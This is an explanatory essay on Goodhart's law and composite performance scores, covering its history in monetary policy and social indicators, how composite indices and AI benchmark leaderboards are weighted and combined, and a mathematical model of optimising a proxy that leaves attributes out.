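# Goodhart's law and composite performance scores

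## Measures, goals and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to lose its connection with what it stood for once people start using it to guide decisions. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the remark in 1975 about the money supply. Other writers have since applied it to exam results, crime figures and almost anything else institutions count. It is especially relevant to composite performance scores, which combine several measurements into one number that stands for something nobody can measure directly, such as the quality of a school.

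Around 1970, in the American city of Texarkana, outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, using teaching machines and individual lessons. Their pay was to depend on how much each pupil's achievement-test score rose. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) recounts that an outside evaluator found the contractors were teaching the answers to particular items on the final test. A pupil who memorizes those answers gets a higher score without knowing more about anything else.

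The children's education was the *goal* in Texarkana. A goal (G) is the quantity one cares about, and usually nobody measures it directly. A *metric* (M) is a measured quantity used to make a decision. The test gain was a metric because it set the contractors' pay. It was also a *proxy*, a metric that takes the place of the goal because it is easier, faster or cheaper to measure.

A *composite score* is one number computed from several measured quantities, called its *components*. For example, a school rating might add up test results, attendance and graduation rates. The score's designer has to decide how much each component counts. People can try to raise the total for its own sake, just as they can with a single test mark.

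Texarkana also shows the difference between a *level*, how high a quantity is at one time, and a *rate*, how fast it is changing. The contractors' pay depended on the change between an early test and a late one, so either a lower early score or a higher late score could increase it. Campbell repeats rumours from remedial education generally that some programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, so that the later gain would look bigger.

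*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or machines select or act to raise a metric. The *Goodhart effect* is the weakening or reversal of the link between M and G under that pressure. Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. People trusted the census but not the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions.

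### The money supply, 1971–75

Goodhart's remark came out of a more technical failure. Central banks want to hold down inflation but cannot set prices, so in the early 1970s many of them targeted the money supply, which looked manageable and seemed to move steadily with incomes and prices. Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations that predicted how much money people and companies would hold, based on their real income, the price level, interest rates and their holdings a quarter earlier. In March 1972 one of them, L. D. D. Price, judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

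Two years later Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested the guide against what had happened. He fitted new equations of the same kind to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict the next ten quarters. The predictions for M1, the narrow measure of money, mostly held, with only two of the ten off by more than twice the equation's standard error, a common threshold for a miss too large to put down to chance. M3, the broad measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the miss was over the threshold. The predictions for companies' holdings of M3 were even less accurate, missing by more than 11 per cent in the third quarter of 1973. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong".

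Hacche's explanation was that banks had begun to compete for deposits in new ways. In 1971, under a policy called Competition and Credit Control, the authorities lifted the ceilings on bank lending and the big clearing banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. These banks then bid for large deposits for the first time and issued certificates of deposit in their own names, which gave companies a new reason to hold money in a form that M3 includes. Hacche's equations explained M3 better when he added the interest rate on those certificates, but he warned that 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to later years.

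Goodhart had worked on the earlier equations himself. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of his 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, he offered the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, an entry for an encyclopedia of central banking, Goodhart (2025) calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have disturbed any monetary relationship, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst, in most countries, for whichever measure of money the authorities had picked as their target.

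The British figures fit that pattern but do not settle the cause. M3 was the measure the Bank was trying to control, but it also included the deposits that banks had begun to compete for, and the government did not publish monetary targets until 1976. The relationship could break down without anyone manipulating M3 to please an official. It had depended on the old rules, and when those changed, the banks responded sensibly. Economists call this reasoning the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that when authorities change how they exercise control, the people they control change their behaviour. Goodhart accepts that his law has the same core but considers it slightly broader, because officials who have set a target also want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they see others manipulating the outcome.

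### Campbell and social indicators

Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

Pressure to improve a measure can make the measure inaccurate, harm the work it tracks, or do both. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. An officer could improve it by not recording a complaint until somebody had solved the crime, which made the rate inaccurate. Jerome Skolnick, whose 1966 study Campbell drew on, found that the pressure had also corrupted justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the department's unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed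 that many of these confessions were false. In an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work, the count could be accurate, but staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service.

Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and a collection of failures cannot show how often indicators stay reliable under heavy use. Some seem to stay reliable, and Campbell named the census and the cost-of-living index as relatively immune. He wanted researchers to find out what protected them.

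### The version everyone quotes

The popular wording of Goodhart's law developed gradually. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986), a City note on Goodhart's new directorship, credited him with teaching that a statistic which gives true readings when used for observation gives false ones when used for control. *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which no longer does much to separate one student from another once everybody expects students to get one.

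These are different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. The Bank could still count M3 correctly in 1973, but the pattern linking M3 to other things had collapsed. Campbell's is that the more an indicator is used, the more corruption there is of both the indicator and the activity behind it. Hoskin and Strathern's sentence doesn't mention degrees or a mechanism, and it is false if taken literally.

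Dan Davies gives two counterexamples in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure. People trying to eliminate smallpox can likewise judge their progress very well by the number of infections. Davies reads the law as being about proxies, which are targets that somebody chose because they believed them to be related to what matters. Goodhart cannot have opposed targets in general, because he advised on the 1989 New Zealand act that began modern inflation targeting, as Davies points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*.

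Davies seems right about Goodhart, but his advice to target the thing itself is a weaker defence against the problem Campbell described. A count of burglaries is about as direct a measure of burglary as possible, but police could still lower crime figures without reducing crime. According to Campbell, they did so during President Nixon's crackdown on crime by recording fewer offences and moving others into less serious categories. Davies allows that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart meant.

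Sources differ on whether Goodhart's law or Campbell's law came first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", while a University of Bonn interview (2023) dates the two laws to about the same time. Goodhart published first, in 1975, and Campbell followed in December 1976. But Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Jeffery Rodamar, who argued Campbell's case in 2018, traces formulations of his law back to 1969. It is not clear that the 1974 version already contained Campbell's law. Priority may not matter much here, since Campbell himself cites descriptions of the same behaviour from about twenty years earlier, including V. F. Ridgway's 1956 essay on the harm that performance measures do and accounts of Soviet factories from 1954 and 1957.

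### A poor summary or a failed target

People who invoke Goodhart's law often mean something simpler, namely that the score was a bad one to begin with. That is a separate complaint, and it can be true of a score that nobody is trying to raise. Suppose a remedial programme admits the pupils with the lowest marks on a first test. Some of them were having a bad day. On a second test the group will on average do better with no teaching at all, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. The average gain is then a poor summary of what the teaching achieved, even if everyone involved is honest. (Campbell lists this among the rumoured tricks, because a programme can also pick its pupils that way on purpose.)

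A good summary measure can fail once somebody tries to raise it. Campbell's Soviet examples show this most clearly. Before planners set production goals, the total weight of a factory's output and the number of items it made were both useful indications of its productivity. A nail factory would make its largest nails if the official goal was weight, and its smallest if the goal was the number of items.

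In Vietnam, the American military adopted the body count as an improvement on earlier estimates of enemy casualties, which had been unbelievably large. Counting only the bodies left on the battlefield was more conservative and easier to verify. But once senior officers began to judge battalions by the count and careers depended on it, having bodies to report became an aim in itself. Campbell connects that aim with the massacre at My Lai.

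*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) similarly separates the work of specifying metrics closer to the true goal from the problem of how people respond to them. In practice, the complaints are competing explanations of the same facts. Davies thinks "teaching to the test" is a misnomer for not testing for the outcomes one wants, which puts the blame on a poor test. Campbell held that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but lose their value when scores become the goal. The Texarkana case supports Campbell's view, since almost any test will fail if the pupils have the answers beforehand.

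Anyone reading a score therefore has to ask how closely M follows G when nobody is acting on M, and whether M still follows G once people are choosing, teaching or manufacturing to raise M. Existing records can often answer the first question, but they are much weaker evidence on the second if they date from before M came under such pressure. The Bank of England had this difficulty because it had a good fit only to data from the 1960s.

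People easily forget to ask either question. Accounting researchers use the word *surrogation* for the habit of treating a measure as the thing it measures. For example, a manager responsible for satisfying customers may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term, found the habit even in managers who had no bonus tied to the measure. The Texarkana contractors used the same idea as a defence, arguing that the agreed goal was by definition a better score on that one test.

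Campbell, like many others, assumed that using several indicators, all acknowledged to be imperfect, would reduce the problem, but Ridgway doubted it. A composite score implements only part of Campbell's suggestion, because it combines several indicators into a single number for people to raise.

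## How a composite score is built and what each step hides

A city that wants a single rating for each of its schools might start with exam marks, attendance and a survey of parents. It has to choose those measurements, convert them to a common scale, decide how much each one counts and pick a formula for combining them. The standard manual for this work is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It also covers filling in missing data and testing how robust the result is, but these four decisions affect the final number most. Each one discards information that readers cannot recover from the rating alone.

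### Choosing the components

The choice of components is partly a value judgement. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes so that people don't judge countries by income alone, combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe both the choice of these three components and their equal weighting as normative, meaning that they depend on values. Anything the designers leave out has no effect on the score, however much it matters.

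A list of components can also include the same thing twice without anyone noticing. AI leaderboards often average models' results on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed its scores for 4,576 models and found that the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Whatever those two tests have in common therefore counts for about a third of an equally weighted average of six.

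When Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth. The ranking as a whole moved much less, with nine of the top ten models staying in the top ten and a Kendall's tau of 0.946. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair, so here about 2.7 per cent of pairs changed order. But thousands of models had similar scores, and 1,477 of them moved by more than 100 places.

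Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how duplicate benchmarks affect a ranking. They took 354 versions of AI models with scores on up to 148 benchmarks and listed some of the benchmarks again with the same results. Models moved only slightly in the ranking, by an average of 1.95 places when every listing counted equally and 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight.

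Lin and Lin also found that expanding a curated set of ten benchmarks to the full pool made the overall ranking slightly better at predicting how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Two tests can overlap a great deal and still each add information, so splitting the weight between them may be safer than deleting one.

### Putting them on a common scale

Nobody can sensibly add exam marks to percentages and survey answers as they stand. According to Paruolo and colleagues, the most common solution is *min-max normalisation*, which turns the lowest value of each component into 0 and the highest into 1:

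x = (X − lowest X) / (highest X − lowest X)

Here X is the original value and x is the rescaled one. The drawback is that the highest and lowest values set the scale for everyone else. Suppose three schools have average exam marks of 60, 70 and 80, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth school joins with an average of 20, the first three scores become 0.67, 0.83 and 1, and the gap between the first two shrinks from 0.5 to 0.17. Now suppose the school with 60 leads the school with 70 by 0.4 on rescaled attendance, and the new school's attendance falls within the existing range. With equal weights, the school with 60 was behind the school with 70 overall and is now ahead, although neither school's results have changed.

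Designers can prevent this by fixing the end points in advance, which also keeps scores comparable from one year to the next. They then have to decide how to score values outside them. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) scores AI agents on how well they run a simulated online clothes shop. On the business component, 0 is the result of an owner who is present but never acts, and 1 is the result of the best of several scripted strategies. Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

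That cut-off caused trouble when the researchers tried to train a model on the score. The model lost money on almost every attempt and so got 0 for business, whether the loss was small or large. The first four training steps gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers then extended the training scale down to −2, so that smaller losses scored higher than larger ones.

Another option is the *z-score*, which measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average:

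x = (X − average X) / standard deviation of X

Converting the components to z-scores gives them all the same spread, so none dominates merely because its values vary more. Paruolo and colleagues warn that z-scores may not work well when a few values are very far from the rest. Z-scores also make comparisons over time difficult if the designer recalculates the average and standard deviation every year. For example, if every school's exam mark rises by ten points, every z-score stays the same.

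*Ranks* are the least sensitive to extreme values, but they discard the distances between scores. Marks of 90, 89 and 50 become first, second and third, so a gap of one mark looks the same as a gap of 39.

A model can have the best average rank without being the best on any dataset. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lost in Aggregation* by adding imaginary models to TabArena, a benchmark that compares 27 machine-learning models on 51 datasets arranged in tables. An imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset could finish first on average rank and on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Another came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it came first on more than half of them, it failed to reach the top ten on four of the five main summary measures.

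Average rank rewards consistency and the avoidance of failure. Among 28 models, coming first instead of sixth gains five places, while coming last instead of sixth loses 22. RealMLP led the leaderboard when TabArena came out, but Tschalzev and colleagues found that it matched the best performance on only two of the 51 datasets. They consider such averages well suited to picking a reliable default. Someone with one dataset may be better off with a model that looks mediocre overall.

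### Weights as rates of exchange

Most composite scores are weighted sums:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The w's are the *nominal weights*, which usually add up to 1. One popular way to set them is to give experts 100 tokens and ask them to put more on the components they consider more important.

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that this asks the experts the wrong question. If the first component falls by one unit, the second has to rise by w₁/w₂ units to keep the score the same. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one unit of the first is always worth 1.5 units of the second, however much of either a country has. The weights in a sum therefore set a rate of exchange between the components, and that rate depends on the units used to measure them.

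One example is an imaginary sustainability index in which €100 million of extra GDP makes up for a fall of one percentage point in the share of species under protection. In a country of a million people, the same trade-off is €100 per person. If the designers switch from total GDP to GDP per person, they have to change the ratio of the two weights from 100 million to 100, even though their view of how much species matter hasn't changed. Normalising the data does not remove the problem, because the right ratio then depends on the range or maximum the designers divided by.

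Designers can set the weights consistently by asking experts about trade-offs. An expert compares two countries that differ on only two components and adjusts one figure until the countries seem equally good. With n components, n − 1 of these judgements are enough to determine all the weights. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that this is much harder than asking about importance, and that it only works with exact figures. Even so, asking one or two such questions is a quick way to catch a bad weight. If exams have a weight of 0.5 in the school rating and attendance has 0.1, both on a scale of 0 to 100, the designer can ask whether one extra exam mark makes up for a five-point fall in attendance.

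### Effective weights

Nominal weights can also mislead people about which components drive the ranking. Take two uncorrelated components with a nominal weight of 0.5 each and standard deviations of 20 and 5. The variance of the score, a measure of how much it differs from case to case, is the sum of two parts:

(0.5² × 20²) + (0.5² × 5²) = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

The first component accounts for 100/106.25 of that, or about 94 per cent, and the second for about 6 per cent. These shares are the *effective weights*. The ranking depends almost entirely on the first component, even though the formula appears to count the two equally.

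In general, a component's effective weight is the covariance between its weighted value and the score, divided by the variance of the score. Dividing each component by its standard deviation solves the problem in this example, but it does not correct for correlations between components. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who scales publications, teaching and administrative work to the same spread and gives them equal weight. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The effective weights are about 23 per cent for publications and 39 per cent for each of the others. Paruolo and colleagues measure influence here by the squared correlation with the total, and by that measure teaching has nearly three times as much influence as publications.

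An effective weight can be negative. If the components with standard deviations of 20 and 5 have a correlation of −0.5, their effective weights are about 108 and −8 per cent. People who do well on the second component then tend to have lower totals, despite its nominal weight of a half. Partly because effective weights can be negative, Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much the score's variance would fall on average if one component stayed fixed. This measure is never negative. They applied it to six published indices, including the HDI and two university league tables, and found that the nominal weights rarely matched it.

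Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, offer a correction that uses the correlations between the components to find coefficients that give each one exactly its intended share. Some of these coefficients can be negative, however. Suppose component A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. For all three to have the same influence, the formula has to be B + C − A, so a school that improved only on A would lose points. Paruolo and colleagues similarly found that, for most of the indices they studied, no set of nonnegative weights could produce the declared importance.

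A designer who evens out the effective weights also changes the rates of exchange. In the example with standard deviations of 20 and 5, dividing each component by its standard deviation makes one point on the second worth four points on the first. Effective weights are more useful to readers of a ranking, because they show which components separate the top from the bottom. People trying to raise their own score care more about the rate of exchange and how hard each component is to move, so these have more influence on where optimisation pressure goes.

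### Combining them

A weighted sum allows full *compensation*, which means that a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. Munda and Nardo point out that in a sustainability index of this kind, economic growth can make up for any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

Other formulas limit this. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and the minimum is simply the lower of the two. The three rules treat an uneven profile very differently:

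| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 10) | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean is 50 for both (90, 10) and (50, 50), so anyone who sees only the mean cannot tell these profiles apart. The geometric mean also lets a strong component make up for a weak one, but at a rate that depends on the profile. At (90, 10), a small improvement in the weaker component raises the score nine times as much as the same improvement in the stronger one, while at (50, 50) a small improvement in either component has the same effect. The geometric mean is zero if any component is zero, and it does not work with negative values, which rules out z-scores. The minimum allows no compensation, so a school that goes from (50, 50) to (90, 50) gets no credit.

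Another option, which Munda and Nardo recommend for designers who want weights to express importance, is to compare countries two at a time. In its simplest form, this method adds up the weights of the components on which each country is ahead and ranks the country with the larger total higher. Munda and Nardo concede that such methods ignore the size of each lead. With three equally weighted components, a country scoring (51, 51, 0) would beat one scoring (50, 50, 100). The comparisons can also form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so the designer needs an extra rule to break it.

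In an average, high scores on some benchmarks can make up for a lower score on another. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model with the highest average over the six benchmarks ranked 441st out of 4,576 on mathematics. That is a good result for an all-rounder, but 440 other models would have been better choices for someone who needed a model for mathematics.

### The Human Development Index

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three components. The United Nations Development Programme then switched to the geometric mean, so that a strong result on income could no longer fully make up for a weak one on health or education.

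Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, objected to the resulting trade-offs. Under the geometric mean, the rate of exchange between life expectancy and income depends on how a country is doing on each. In a poor country with 0.6 on the life expectancy component and 0.2 on income, a rise of about 0.011 in the income component offsets a fall in the life expectancy component to 0.57. The old formula would have required a rise of 0.03. In a rich country with 0.9 on both, offsetting the same 0.03 fall takes a rise of about 0.031. The income component also uses the logarithm of income, so a given rise in the component takes fewer dollars in a poor country.

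The new index therefore put a much lower value on life expectancy in poor countries than in rich ones. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still improve its HDI with a little economic growth. He also thought the index valued extra schooling too highly. In his view, a different formula could have limited compensation between components while avoiding most of these problems, and the index's publishers should have made the trade-offs explicit.

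The Programme had a good reason to limit compensation, because an arithmetic mean treats a rich, unhealthy country as equal to one moderately good at everything. But Ravallion's criticism also seems right. The geometric mean still has rates of exchange, and they are harder to see because they differ from country to country. A designer who uses a geometric mean should work out these rates for a few real cases, including the worst-off, before publishing.

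### Gains and losses inside an average

Even a single benchmark result is a composite, because it averages hundreds of questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, item by item. They used 900 items from public benchmarks, of which 500 tested knowledge, 100 mathematics and 300 instruction following. They ran each model on each item 50 times to separate real changes from luck. They counted an item as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times as a check, the procedure found essentially no false changes.

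Xu and Wu compared three pairs of models on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons some items got reliably better while others got reliably worse. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the mathematics average rose by 7.3 points, with 17 per cent of items reliably better and 6 per cent reliably worse. The same upgrade raised the instruction-following average by 1.9 points, with 11.3 per cent of items better and 8.3 per cent worse. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following average fell by 2 points, yet 10.7 per cent of items improved.

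These shares are probably higher than they would be on most well-known benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had mixed results. They rejected popular ones such as GPQA Diamond because the models' answers to most questions varied too little.

Some of the losses also depended on how strictly the benchmark marked answers. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking that allows small formatting differences. The strict figure is the relevant one for a company whose software breaks when the format is wrong, but it probably exaggerates the problem for someone reading the answers.

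Studies of other models found similar movements. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of items changed reliably between two versions of a small Llama model, and 28 per cent between two versions of a small Qwen model, although average accuracy rose in both cases. Testing each item only once would have missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) used automatic methods to improve the instructions given to the model GPT-4o-mini, and tested it on 393 questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model got eight more questions right than before, with 31 new correct answers and 23 new mistakes.

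### When the weights hardly matter

Rankings can also be very stable when the scoring method changes. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 13 AI models on financial tasks that require software tools, and averaged nine metrics into one overall score. They then dropped each metric in turn, rebalanced the groups of metrics and replaced the average with the median. At most one pair of models swapped places in any of these tests (Kendall's tau was never below 0.974), and the top three never changed.

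The StoreBench score gives a nominal weight of 70 per cent to business results, 20 per cent to reliability and 10 per cent to continuity, which is the share of the shop's opening periods that the agent attended. Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried doubling the weight of reliability by taking the difference from business results, and they tried counting business results alone. In both cases, the top four of the seven models and the last one kept their places.

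The published averages for those seven models help to explain why. Business results and reliability have a correlation of about 0.9, so an agent that is good at one is usually good at the other, and how the designer divides the weight between them makes little difference. Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, so that measure did not distinguish between them. The effective weights are roughly 87 per cent for business results, 13 per cent for reliability and 0 per cent for continuity.

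Continuity is still useful, because an agent that stopped early would lose points. In the training experiment, the untrained model averaged only 0.521 on continuity, so the measure would have had a real effect among weaker agents. Effective weights depend on who is being scored, so a designer has to recalculate them when the group changes.

The Open LLM Leaderboard was less stable, at least at the top. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights and got a different leader in 38 per cent of them, with 23 models coming first at least once. When they kept the weights closer to equal, the leader changed in 12 per cent of sets. FinTrace was more stable partly because it has only 13 models, with scores spread between 0.412 and 0.788, so most gaps are too large for a change of weights to reverse. Among the leaderboard's 4,576 models, the leader is bound to have close rivals.

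A ranking can stay stable under re-weighting even when some of the score's components are poor, so re-weighting tests cannot show whether a metric measures anything useful. The last-placed model in FinTrace, Qwen-3.5-9B, got perfect marks for taking few steps and for never repeating itself, mainly because it hardly used its tools. Those two metrics supplied more than half of its overall score, but it still came last because it did badly on everything else.

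### The case for one number, and how to check it

Even if a designer responds to these problems by publishing only the components, someone who has to choose one model to install, or decide which schools to inspect first, will still combine the evidence somehow. People who do this in their heads also use weights, but nobody else can examine them, whereas a published formula can be disputed. Averaging also partly cancels out random errors in the components. And a single number is easier to remember and discuss than a table, which helps the HDI compete for attention with GDP.

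Anyone who designs or judges a composite score can run simple checks on existing data, but these checks cannot predict how people will behave once the score affects them.

The first check is to drop each component in turn and recalculate the ranking. It is best to examine the overall ranking separately from the decision that depends on it, because the top model on the Open LLM Leaderboard lost first place even though tau stayed at 0.946. A component whose removal changes nothing may duplicate another or have the same value for everyone. It is also worth testing different combinations of components. Sha and Zhao found that a well-chosen set of four benchmarks reproduced the full ranking with a tau of 0.943, while the worst set of four reached only 0.764. They concluded that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

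The designer should then vary the weights, ideally thousands of times, and report how often the decision changes. If a different candidate wins in a third of the trials, announcing a group of leaders is more honest than announcing a winner. The designer should also test the scale and the formula in the same way, for instance by replacing min-max values with z-scores or the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean.

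The designer can compute effective weights in a few lines of code and should report them wherever the nominal weights appear. If the two sets differ widely, the designer can rescale the components, change the nominal weights or explain the difference. In each case, they should also check the resulting rates of exchange between components.

Finally, the designer should publish the components themselves, with individual test items where possible. Readers with different priorities can then apply their own weights, and a company that depends on one kind of task can see whether an upgrade performs worse on it. Xu and Wu released all their models' responses, so others can mark them again under different rules without querying models that the vendor may since have changed or withdrawn.

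## What happens to a quantity the score leaves out

All of these checks examine components already in the score. They cannot detect a quantity the designer left out, such as a school's music teaching or, if the score measures only current levels of achievement, how fast its pupils are improving.

Leaving a quantity out of a score is the same as giving it a weight of zero. For a school trying to raise its score, that is very different from even a small weight, such as 0.05. If music has a small weight, a school that cancels its last weekly music lesson loses a few points and has to gain more than that elsewhere to raise its overall score. If music has no weight, cancelling the lesson doesn't lower the score, so any use of the hour that raises exam marks even slightly will improve it.

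Giving music a low weight in the score doesn't always protect it. If every hour moved from music to exam practice adds the same amount to exam marks, a school that raises its score by moving one hour can keep raising it until no music is left. The low weight protects music when each extra hour of exam practice adds less than the one before, which is probably more common.

### A model of an incomplete goal

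*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens when an AI system's objective leaves something out. The mathematics does not depend on the optimiser being a machine.

In the model, the goal depends on L quantities, called attributes, and increases with each of them. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are feasible. Raising any attribute brings the state closer to that limit, and at the limit one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimiser gradually changes the state of the world, without regard to the goal, and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

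Theorem 1 is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the process has settled while an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave slack in the constraint, which the optimiser could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process cannot have settled. This argument works for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by reweighting those attributes.

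Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts to users. The goal is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The imagined designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

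Suppose also that none of the four can fall below zero. The total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. An optimiser that maximises only ad revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the goal falls from 20 to 14.1.

Even a small weight on diversity and well-being would have helped, because raising well-being from 0 to 1 lowers the sum of ad revenue and engagement by only 0.07. If diversity and well-being each had a fifth of the weight of ad revenue or engagement, they would end up at about 1.4 each and the goal would be 16.6.

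The damage is easy to miss if the system starts out of balance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a starting point with high diversity and well-being, from which the goal at first rises along with the proxy. With round numbers, and assuming that the optimiser draws equally on diversity and well-being, the path looks like this:

| Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
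|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Anyone who tested the proxy between the first two rows would conclude that it worked well. The last step raises the proxy by only 1 per cent but accounts for nearly a third of the fall from the peak.

### How large the loss can be

The floor of zero limits the loss in this example to 5.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the omitted attributes to their floors may not be a bad outcome, depending on how low the floors are and how much the attributes matter at those levels.

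The loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted quantity has no lower limit. Suppose two quantities can add up to at most 10, but either can go below zero, as a company's cash balance can. Let x units of either be worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. At 5 each, their total value is about 1.94. If the proxy includes only one of them, the optimiser keeps raising it by lowering the other. The total value is about −30 when the included quantity is 15 and the omitted one is −5, and about −1,022 when they are 20 and −10. The included quantity can never be worth more than 1, while the damage from the omitted one roughly doubles with each unit it loses.

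Theorem 2 gives the general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough brings the goal below any chosen level, however low. First, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough.

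Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the set to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the gain in the goal per unit of the constraint that the attribute uses. Compactness follows if three things are true:

- each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and tends to zero;
- the goal and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
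- every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the constraint per unit.

The theorem holds whatever method the optimiser uses, but it is about the long run. It doesn't show how soon the goal starts to fall, and an optimiser that stops early may do only good. The condition on floors is probably the most useful part for a designer. Omitting a quantity that can only fall to a tolerable minimum is much safer than omitting debt, pollution or staff exhaustion, which can keep getting worse.

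### Holding things fixed or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. Both assume that the goal has no increasing returns and that the constraint has no economies of scale.

One remedy is to stop the optimiser from changing the omitted attributes. If the proxy counts the included attributes the same way the goal does, any rise in the proxy then raises the goal by the same amount. Suppose ad revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 5 each. The squares add up to 52, below the limit of 100, so the optimiser can raise ad revenue and engagement to 5 without changing the other two, and the goal rises from 12 to 20. But from the starting point in the table, the squares already add up to 100, so the optimiser cannot improve anything, although a better balance exists. The remedy also requires the optimiser to leave alone a long list of things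 that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, a person looks at the current state and changes the proxy, keeps it or switches the optimiser off. The proxy should cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. In the example these are the scarcest ones, so ad revenue and engagement are the right choice only until all four attributes reach 5.

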